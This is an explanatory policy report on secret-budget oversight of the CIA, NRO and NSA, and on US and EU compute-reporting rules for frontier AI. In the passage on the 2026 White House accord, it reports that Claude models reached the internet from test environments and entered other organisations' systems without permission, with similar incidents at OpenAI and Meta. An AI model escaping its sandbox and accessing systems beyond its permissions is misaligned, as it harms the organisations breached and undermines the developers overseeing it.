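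The few legislators who could ask questions often chose not to. In 1957 Carl Hayden, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he was too busy for a hearing. He later told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that they didn't need to meet because the agency already had its money. The next year Clarence Cannon, Hayden's counterpart in the House, called Dulles in on a Sunday afternoon. Cannon apparently mistook him for his brother, the Secretary of State, and the two swapped stories for two hours. Cannon's only question about the budget was whether Dulles had enough money. Three other congressmen were visibly unhappy, so a CIA lawyer arranged a proper briefing for them without telling Cannon.

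Oversight was tougher in other years. John Taber, who had sat in on Engel's meeting with Patterson in 1945, ran the House subcommittee in 1953 and 1954. He expanded its staff to include five professionals, held 15 meetings with CIA officials and helped cut the agency's budget by 15 per cent. Cannon himself questioned Dulles for seven hours in March 1960. In a review of David Barrett's history for *Intelligence in Recent Public Literature*, Snider accepts that relations in this period were more complicated than their reputation as the "dark ages" of oversight suggests.

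Still, the quality of the scrutiny depended on the chairman and his mood that year. In 1964 Senator Richard Russell suggested a cut "just to let you know that Congress is around", and the CIA lost $25 million of an increase it had expected. Such a cut reminded the agency who controlled its money, but legislators could make it without knowing what the money was for.

### A constitutional duty without a plaintiff

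The US Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money. William Richardson, a taxpayer, argued that the CIA Act violated this clause by letting the agency account for its spending with a certificate.

In *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Richardson, a taxpayer, had no standing, the legal right to bring a case. A plaintiff in a federal court normally has to show a particular injury. An earlier ruling, *Flast v. Cohen*, had let taxpayers challenge certain spending programmes that broke a specific constitutional limit, but Richardson was challenging a reporting rule, and the majority saw no adequate link between that rule and his position as a taxpayer. Open Casebook's *Summary of United States v. Richardson* quotes the Court as calling his claim a "general grievance", one he shared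 with the whole public.

The Court therefore never decided whether the CIA Act met the constitutional duty. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that if no individual could sue, the Constitution may have left the matter to Congress and, through elections, to the voters. But voters and most members of Congress had no figures to judge by.

### From a few chairmen to two committees

In December 1974, after press reports of the CIA's covert campaign against Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the agency from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. Reports that the CIA had also spied on Americans at home led each house to open an inquiry in 1975.

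The inquiries under Senator Frank Church and Congressman Otis Pike, best known for their findings on assassination plots and domestic surveillance, also examined intelligence spending. Church's staff concluded that Congress lacked the information to make accurate or timely judgments about CIA funding. The agency did not tell Congress which alternatives it had rejected or how well its covert programmes had worked, and it had no independent auditor. Pike's report, which leaked to the press, estimated that intelligence cost three to four times what officials had told Congress. William Colby, then the CIA's director, had told Pike's committee in August 1975 that the agency's four congressional subcommittees could have any budget information they wanted, which may have been true, but they had to know enough to ask for it.

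The Senate created a permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House created its own in July 1977. Until then the CIA had needed only an annual appropriation, because its founding law served as a standing authorisation. Now the new committees also had to authorise the amount. In early 1977 the Senate committee's budget subcommittee held 40 hours of hearings and examined 11 volumes of material, including a project-by-project review of covert operations. The committee cut two small covert programmes that the president had approved, but the appropriations committees still decided how much money the CIA received, and the agency persuaded them to restore both.

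The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required every intelligence agency to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", a duty Congress had first devised for atomic energy. It also cut the number of committees entitled to reports on covert operations from eight to two, which addressed the CIA's complaint that too many people were hearing its secrets.

### How the system works

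A year's intelligence budget now goes through Congress roughly as follows:

1. The agencies send the committees classified justification books, which can run to several hundred pages for a single agency.
2. Staff with security clearances study the books and prepare questions. Members themselves need no clearance, because their office gives them access.
3. Each committee writes a bill whose public text leaves out most of the amounts. A classified annex contains them, and the bill gives the annex the force of law.
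4. Other members can ask to read the annex in a secure room before they vote. Snider reports that few do.
5. The appropriations committees provide the money, most of it inside the defence budget.
6. After the financial year ends, the government publishes the total for national intelligence programmes, without a breakdown by agency.

Congress took three decades to require publication of the total intelligence budget. Church's committee proposed publishing it in 1976, but George Bush, then the CIA's director, asked it not to. The committee left the decision to the full Senate, which never published the figure. In response to a lawsuit, the government released the total for 1997, which was $26.6 billion, and since 2007 the law has required it to publish the total every year. The figure shows the public whether spending is rising, but not what the money buys.

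Congress learns of covert operations through a separate process. The president normally reports them to both intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit the notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The executive has also used similar small briefings for surveillance. In 2003, after one of these briefings, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, complained in a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate what he had heard because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer.

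### A headquarters in Virginia

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates American spy satellites, and the government kept its existence secret until 1992. In the late 1980s its staff worked at separate Air Force, Navy and CIA sites, and senators on the intelligence committee pressed the NRO to bring its staff together. The NRO bought 68 acres at Westfields, near Washington's Dulles airport, and began building a four-tower headquarters there, using the contractor Rockwell as cover.

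*NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), the record of an August 1994 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, shows that committee members had supported the National Reconnaissance Office's move to a new headquarters and knew that construction was under way. In November 1992, NRO officials briefed the committee's staff on a proposal to shift $22 million to the project. One of their charts gave a cost of $175 a square foot, but they did not give a total. At that rate, the planned 1.06 million square feet would cost about $186 million. The full budget, which the committee's auditors obtained in 1994, was $347 million. When President Clinton declassified the project that August, the official figure became $310 million.

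Part of the gap arose because the figures covered different items. The 1992 rate excluded furniture, for example, while the $310 million covered furniture and computers. James Woolsey, the director of central intelligence, explained that $347 million was the amount budgeted and $310 million the likely final cost. Like the cost of training an AI model, these figures were hard to interpret without knowing what they included.

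The committee had missed the total largely because the NRO put the headquarters in the "base", a lump sum for continuing activities that the justification books separated from new initiatives. The base attracts less attention because it looks much the same from year to year. The NRO put the headquarters there again in its 1995 request, even though Congress had by then demanded full details of everything, including the base. According to Senator Howard Metzenbaum, the NRO had never budgeted separately for the building even internally, and it struggled to work out the cost when the auditors asked. Woolsey admitted that he too had learned the total only very recently.

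The senators accepted some of the blame. Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, said the committee should have asked more questions, and his vice-chairman, John Warner, noted that Congress could have cut off the money in any earlier year. Their amendment, *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557* (Congressional Record, 1994), barred the NRO from spending more than $310 million on the project without specific approval. It also withheld $50 million of the agency's other funds until the executive branch finished a review, as DeConcini explained in *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (Congressional Record, 1994).

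The NRO said in its defence that it had told Congress about the building repeatedly. *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), an article from the NRO's own historical centre, reports that investigators found 22 letters about the building that Martin Faga, the NRO's director from 1989 to 1993, had written to the committees. Faga had once worked for the House intelligence committee and said he kept a careful record because members "all think they understand real estate". The NRO also had a December 1992 letter approving the $22 million transfer, and it took this as approval of the fourth tower. The House committee sided with the agency. The committee's senior Republican, Larry Combest, called the charges of deception "absolutely erroneous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency* (1994).

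A joint Defense Department and CIA review in November 1994 found no intent to mislead Congress and judged the cost per square foot reasonable. But it also found that the NRO had ignored budgeting guidelines under which the headquarters would have counted as a new initiative, and that the building had room for 500 to 1,000 more people than the NRO planned to put there. The Defense Department and the CIA jointly ran the NRO, so the review's criticisms are more persuasive than its reassurances.

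Accounts of how the audit began also differ. DeConcini traced it to a general survey of intelligence buildings. According to a magazine article cited by Moreno, a committee staff member noticed the site on his way to the airport in January 1994. He had already heard about four buildings in a briefing, but their size astonished him.

### Four billion dollars left over

The questions about the headquarters led to the discovery that the NRO had built up a reserve of unspent money. Congressional staff believed the reserve had helped pay for the building, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Estimates of the reserve rose from more than $1 billion in 1995 to about $2 billion early in 1996, and to $4 billion that May, after a new chief financial officer went through the accounts.

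In the Congressional Record for 22 May 1996, Norman Dicks, the House committee's senior Democrat, explained how the money had accumulated. Congress paid for satellites in yearly instalments, and the NRO kept some money in reserve so that a late budget would not interrupt the work. Between seven and twelve programmes had such balances. Combest, by then the committee's chairman, added that some existing satellites had worked so well that the agency could put off replacing them. Each programme's reserve might have looked sensible on its own. But the NRO had not properly reported the combined total to Congress or to the director of central intelligence, so the committees had been approving new money without knowing how much earlier funding was left.

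Both men insisted that the NRO had neither lost nor misspent the money, and Dicks blamed "lousy bookkeeping". Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, suspected that the agency had been clever rather than careless. Much of the surplus, including $820 million for operations in Bosnia, had gone to other defence purposes instead of reducing the deficit, according to Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected*. Frank argued that this gave officials no incentive to report a surplus in future. He also pointed out that the $4 billion was more than the cut to intelligence spending that Bernie Sanders was proposing that day.

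Frank made a good point about incentives, but the affair did have consequences for the people in charge. Lewthwaite reported in *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office* that the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill, lost their jobs in February 1996. Congress also barred the NRO from carrying forward more than one month's worth of money.

### Telephone records

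In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). It required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls, including the numbers, times and lengths but not what anyone said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had agreed that nearly everyone's call records could count as relevant.

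The intelligence committees already knew about the programme. Before Congress voted to renew section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the executive sent the committees classified papers describing it and asked them to make the papers available to all members of Congress. The Senate committee offered the papers to other senators both times. The House committee offered them to other representatives in 2010. In 2011, when dozens of newly elected members were about to vote on the law for the first time, it offered briefings but not the papers.

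Members who took up the offer had to read the papers in a secure room and could not discuss them in public. They could not ask an outside lawyer whether the government was reading the law correctly, or tell constituents why they were voting against it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not describe the interpretation. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew about the telephone records but could not contradict him without revealing the secret. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but either house can discipline a member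 who discloses classified information.

In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection. The government argued that Congress had endorsed the programme by renewing the law, but the judges would not assume that members had approved something many of them did not know about. Congress ended the programme a few weeks later. The leaders of both intelligence committees had defended it after the leak, so giving other members better access might not have changed the committees' position, but it would at least have allowed an informed vote. In July 2013, less than two months after the leak, an amendment to stop the collection failed in the House by only 205 votes to 217.

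### Secrecy, incentives and expertise

Many critics blame secrecy for failures like these. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Get Smarter* (1994) called the NRO headquarters a textbook example of how unnecessary secrecy blocks oversight. A speaker quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996) argued that there would never be enough inspectors and committee members to check everything, but that published figures would let journalists and citizens help. Secrecy keeps most outsiders from spotting problems and alerting Congress, so Congress has to rely on its own monitoring.

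In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart puts more of the blame on Congress itself. She argues that intelligence oversight wins few votes because it produces little that members can show their constituents, and few interest groups follow the subject closely enough to reward good work. Members also lack expertise, since most arrive without experience of intelligence and the House's term limits force them off the committee once they have gained some. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004. Zegart also criticises Congress for dividing power over the budget, which leaves the appropriators in control of the money although the intelligence committees know the programmes best. Congress could change its term limits and committee powers without declassifying anything. She thinks it has mostly failed to do so because influential members would lose some of their power.

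Snider gives a more favourable view of the committees. He was the Senate committee's general counsel during the headquarters dispute, so he is not neutral, but he does not hide their faults. He calls budget oversight before the mid-1970s "cursory at best" and finds that it improved as soon as the new committees took over. Professional staff now do most of the detailed work, and members rarely look closely at anything except covert operations. Snider also credits Congress with keeping the CIA's funding steady, which matters because intelligence capabilities take years to build. Steady funding helps the agency, but it is little evidence that the committees would notice waste.

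The NRO cases support Zegart more than they support the critics of secrecy. The Senate committee had the clearances, the legal right to ask and the power to withhold money, and its staff had seen the cost per square foot almost two years before the hearing. One multiplication would have given the total, but nobody had much reason to do it. Secrecy still made the problem worse, because it kept out reporters and others who might have done the calculation. In the telephone case, secrecy was the main obstacle. Wyden had spent ten years on the committee by 2011 and was determined to challenge the programme, but he could not make his case in public until Snowden revealed the programme.

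## Reporting to the US government by executive order and voluntary accord

Frontier AI has no public budget for Congress to examine, so in October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial production, to make developers report large training runs and computing clusters to the Commerce Department. Companies answered a first survey in early 2024, and the department then proposed quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal took effect. In 2026 his administration made voluntary arrangements with the same companies. These arrangements cover tests and safety controls but, as far as published accounts show, not compute or spending.

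### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create new powers over private companies, so Biden's order had to rely on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to demand information from companies, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what American industry can produce.

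Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be adapted to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks such as designing biological weapons. Their developers had to report:

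- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company did about the problems they found.

The other duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

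The order based its reporting requirement on training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, and section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing them. In 2024 the department noted that 10^26 was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. California later used the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, after the order was no longer in force.

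A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Because the order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, an owner might have had to use the chips' faster 8-bit speed, which would lower the threshold to roughly 50,000 chips. A developer with a smaller cluster could still cross the model threshold by training for longer, and would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

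Neither duty covered money. A developer had to disclose a planned training run but not its cost.

### The first reports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave them 30 days to answer and told Reuters that a company unwilling to comply would be "a red flag for me" (Shepardson, 2024). In remarks reproduced by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she said the survey covered every new large language model a company trained, which was much broader than the executive order's threshold.

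The test results were probably hard to compare. The companies had committed to a set of test categories, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had not yet written a common standard, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

Officials have published very little about what they received. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that companies had reported red-team results, large computing clusters, and plans to train powerful models. It names no company and gives no totals. The closest thing to a count is a September 2024 estimate by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters.

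The secrecy came from section 705, which bars officials from disclosing the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. In July 2024 Holmes filed a public-records request with NIST, *AI disclosures* (2024), for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had submitted. Six months later The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) that the public still knew little about how the exchanges had worked.

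Section 4.2 did not require the department to give Congress the reports or a summary of them. Biden did send Congress a formal message, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, about the order's separate plan to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. He had invoked a different emergency law for that plan. In March 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the order titled "White House Overreach on AI". According to Akin's *House Committees Hold Hearings on AI Implementation and IP Protections* (2024), the chair, Nancy Mace, and several witnesses questioned the use of the Defense Production Act, while the senior Democrat, Gerry Connolly, defended the order.

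### The proposal for quarterly reports

A single survey soon goes out of date, so in September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent system. The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets out a routine with fixed deadlines:

1. By 15 January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months.
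2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.
4. After a report, a company with nothing new to declare would confirm this each quarter. It could stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The six-month horizon was the most useful feature, because officials would learn of a training run before it began if it was planned at least a quarter ahead. The reporting duty covered American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States.

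The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would leave out sites with slower links. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting simply by spreading a fast, connected cluster across several buildings. The new text kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but specified that this be counted "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some calculations and inflates the advertised speed.

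The text was less precise about training runs. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but did not specify whether a developer should add up the compute from several runs for the same model. The CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that the term "training run" was unclear and asked for consistent guidance on counting compute. It recommended drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's narrower method, which would have produced lower totals.

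The bureau's questions had to cover the topics in Biden's order, but the proposal also let it ask about others. Its ordinary industry surveys include finances, research and investment, so it could have asked what companies were spending on training, although the proposal did not list that subject.

### Objections to the proposal

The most vocal objection was to the rule's legal basis. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the proposal abused emergency powers because AI was not an emergency. In testimony to Congress, the Cato Institute added that the president was claiming regulatory power while legislators were still debating policy, and that such power is hard to take back.

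Charlie Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the fullest reply. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, energy and homeland security. Presidents of both parties have used it for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. The bureau had also already surveyed the AI industry once, in 1994. Bullock concedes that section 705 had mostly supported one-off studies, whereas this rule would require reporting indefinitely, but he finds nothing in the Act that forbids this.

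Bullock also thought a lawsuit unlikely, because only the companies covered by the rule would be well placed to bring one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year and more time to answer, and OpenAI wanted limits on what the bureau could collect and how it could use it. Bullock's reading of the statute is persuasive, but no court ever tested it. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have settled the argument about authority and prevented a later president from cancelling the duty alone.

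The argument about burden centered on the bureau's estimate that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and concluded that this was too low, because a report would need work from engineers, testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber asked for annual reports, while the CCIA would have accepted two a year and wanted 60 days to answer questions.

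The bureau may well have underestimated the work, but even ten times its estimate would be less than two full-time employees per company, a trivial expense compared with running tens of thousands of chips for two months. Belfield adds that a developer must already know when, where and how it will train a frontier model, so reporting mostly means writing down existing plans. The Chamber's stronger complaint was that the text did not make clear whether an owner had to describe the same cluster again every quarter.

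Data security was a stronger objection. The reports would have gathered in one place the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and details of the defences around its most valuable models, and the bureau proposed to receive notifications by ordinary email. The CCIA asked for a secure way to submit them, a published security protocol and a limit on how much the bureau collected. Both the CCIA and the Chamber wanted an explicit exemption from public-records requests. The bureau could answer that request by citing section 705, which already made the reports confidential. But confidentiality rules would not protect the reports from hackers, and the bureau had not decided how to store the data and had asked for advice on it.

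### After the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that this halted the proposed rule and the existing duty to submit test results, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) likewise describes the effect as immediate. Many of the order's other products survived because agencies had already published their studies, but reporting was valuable mainly for its continuing updates. Section 705 remained law, but the administration was no longer under an order to use that power for AI.

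Some developers still gave the government access to their models voluntarily. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover other developers or provide for publishing results. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

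On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration shelved it after industry complaints (Defense One, 2026). The final order forbids agencies from turning the arrangement into a licensing system.

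The order's voluntary framework covers models with advanced hacking abilities, however much compute was used to train them. The NSA leads work on the classified tests, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified tests with the European Union's published criteria. A capability test can at least catch models that a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss, including, by Anthropic's account, most of the models it released in 2026.

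Agencies had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. It was still confidential on 9 September, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Outsiders therefore did not fully know what the government asked participating companies to provide. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expected that companies might face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. It also warned, much as the CCIA had two years earlier, that gathering such details in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

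### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

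1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
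4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

The concern about break-ins came from recent incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

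Published accounts of the accord mention no duty to report training compute, chips or spending. The layers they describe send findings up to the company's board rather than to a regulator. An auditor might see compute records while checking how a company monitors training, but the accord does not make counting compute part of the auditor's job. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

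On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

The accord originally had no timetable. Officials met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Outsiders can easily see whether a company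 has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has examined anything important.

### Compulsory reports and voluntary controls

| | Biden's order and 2024 proposal | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Planned runs, clusters, security, test results | Access to models, mainly to test hacking ability | Audits and internal reports on safety controls |
| Main recipient | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies | Company boards |
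| Legal force | Mandatory, with civil and criminal penalties | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Durability | Ended with the order in January 2025 | Any president can revoke it | Lasts while companies choose to comply |
| Duty to inform Congress | None in section 4.2 or the proposal | None among the tasks the Congressional Research Service lists | None in the four layers |

Under the older system, officials would have learned about a training run while it was still being planned. The June order improves on this in one respect by letting them test the model itself, but its 30-day window is tied to release. A company that keeps a model for its own use, as Anthropic has done, may never trigger that window. A quarterly report would have covered such a model if its training run passed the threshold.

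Voluntary arrangements can put more pressure on companies than their wording suggests. Trump called the accord morally binding, and few companies would want to be the first to break a public promise to the president. The administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. That gives developers a reason to cooperate early, although the government still depends on them choosing to show it their models.

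The reporting duty Biden imposed lapsed in a day. The voluntary commitments he had obtained from AI companies in 2023 were never legally binding, and they were not very secure either. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The 2026 accord states that it may eventually make sense to write its steps into law.

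Congress received no regular account of AI training from any of these arrangements. The NSA's role may give the intelligence committees a way to get information, but most members would again have to rely on a few colleagues. The order did not define a covered frontier model, so the Congressional Research Service could not give members a definition in its July briefing. The service asked whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release. A testing law would give officials firmer access to models, but legislators would still not learn how much compute or money went into them unless the law also required those figures.

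## Notification and inspection under the EU AI Act

The European Union set its reporting duty in a statute, the AI Act, which no single leader can revoke. A company that plans to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and offer it in Europe must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, often before training starts. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests that month, but published accounts describe questions about safety, security and copyright, not training compute.

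### What a developer has to declare

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and calls them a "provider". A provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. For example, Alder, an invented company with headquarters in Canada, would have to appoint one before selling a language model to European customers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules regardless of its training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes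 with the most advanced capabilities. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

Under *Article 52* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission reasons that developers know this early because they have to reserve computing capacity well ahead. Alder should therefore estimate its total training compute before its main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, Alder must still track its actual use, even after release, in case later training takes the model past the threshold.

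The guidelines list two items for the notice: the estimated compute to two significant figures, and a description of how Alder worked it out, including any approximations. They do not mention the number of chips, the location of the data centre or the cost. The American proposal of 2024 would also have covered the location of large clusters and plans for the next six months. Under the EU rule, a company that settles its plans a week before a run could notify a week after the run starts and still be on time.

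### Counting to 10^25

As a general rule, Alder must count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the parameters. If Alder starts from an existing model's parameters, it must add the compute used to produce them. It must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples it throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible.

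Alder's total need not include safety tests, exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data. Alder can also leave out the training of helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, and of any teacher model used for distillation.

Suppose Alder's plan looks like this:

- **Pretraining.** A model with 150 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
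- **Synthetic data.** An older model of the same size writes 4 trillion tokens, and Alder keeps the best 1 trillion for the pretraining set. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the cost is 2 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Alder expects these to take 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.08 × 10^25, which Alder reports as 1.1 × 10^25. If Alder had counted only the tokens it kept, the synthetic data would have accounted for 0.3 × 10^24 and the total would have been 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

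Alder could instead estimate the total from its hardware. About 5,000 H100-class chips running for 62 or 63 days at 40 per cent utilisation would give the same figure. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so Alder cannot lower its figure by training with 8-bit numbers.

Alder may use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports, and it must document its assumptions. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but it means a company could exceed the threshold without knowing it. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might use 1.04 × 10^25, and it would have no reason to notify until it found the excess through its own tracking. Alder's discarded tokens account for only about 8 per cent of its total. Leaving them out on purpose would break the rules, but an auditor could struggle to tell the omission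 from an honest error.

Excluding teacher models leaves a bigger gap. Casper and colleagues would count them, but the EU's method would leave the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 out of the total for DeepSeek-V3. A company could train one very large model for its own use and distil it into several smaller products, each below 10^25 FLOP. The large model would need a separate notice only if the company put it on the EU market. The Commission's examples of putting a model on the market include using it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Using the large model to train a commercial one might qualify, but the guidelines do not list that example.

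### Modifying someone else's model

Suppose that Alder publishes its model's parameters and another invented company, Birch, trains the model further. Birch becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute that went into the original. Birch must then send its own notice, because Alder's model is presumed to pose systemic risk and so Birch's version is too. If Birch uses less compute, it normally has no provider's duties.

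The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. If Birch does not know Alder's total and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For an original model that took 10^26 FLOP, this fallback lets a company use only a tenth as much compute before it becomes a provider as it could if it knew the total.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently use at least a third of the compute used to train the original model. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying under the limit, and together change it greatly.

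### Contesting the presumption

Alder can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. The burden of proof is on Alder, which should supply test scores, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission strongly advises adding the number of parameters and training examples, the model's design and the training techniques. A company that claims an exception may therefore tell the Commission far more than one that only notifies it.

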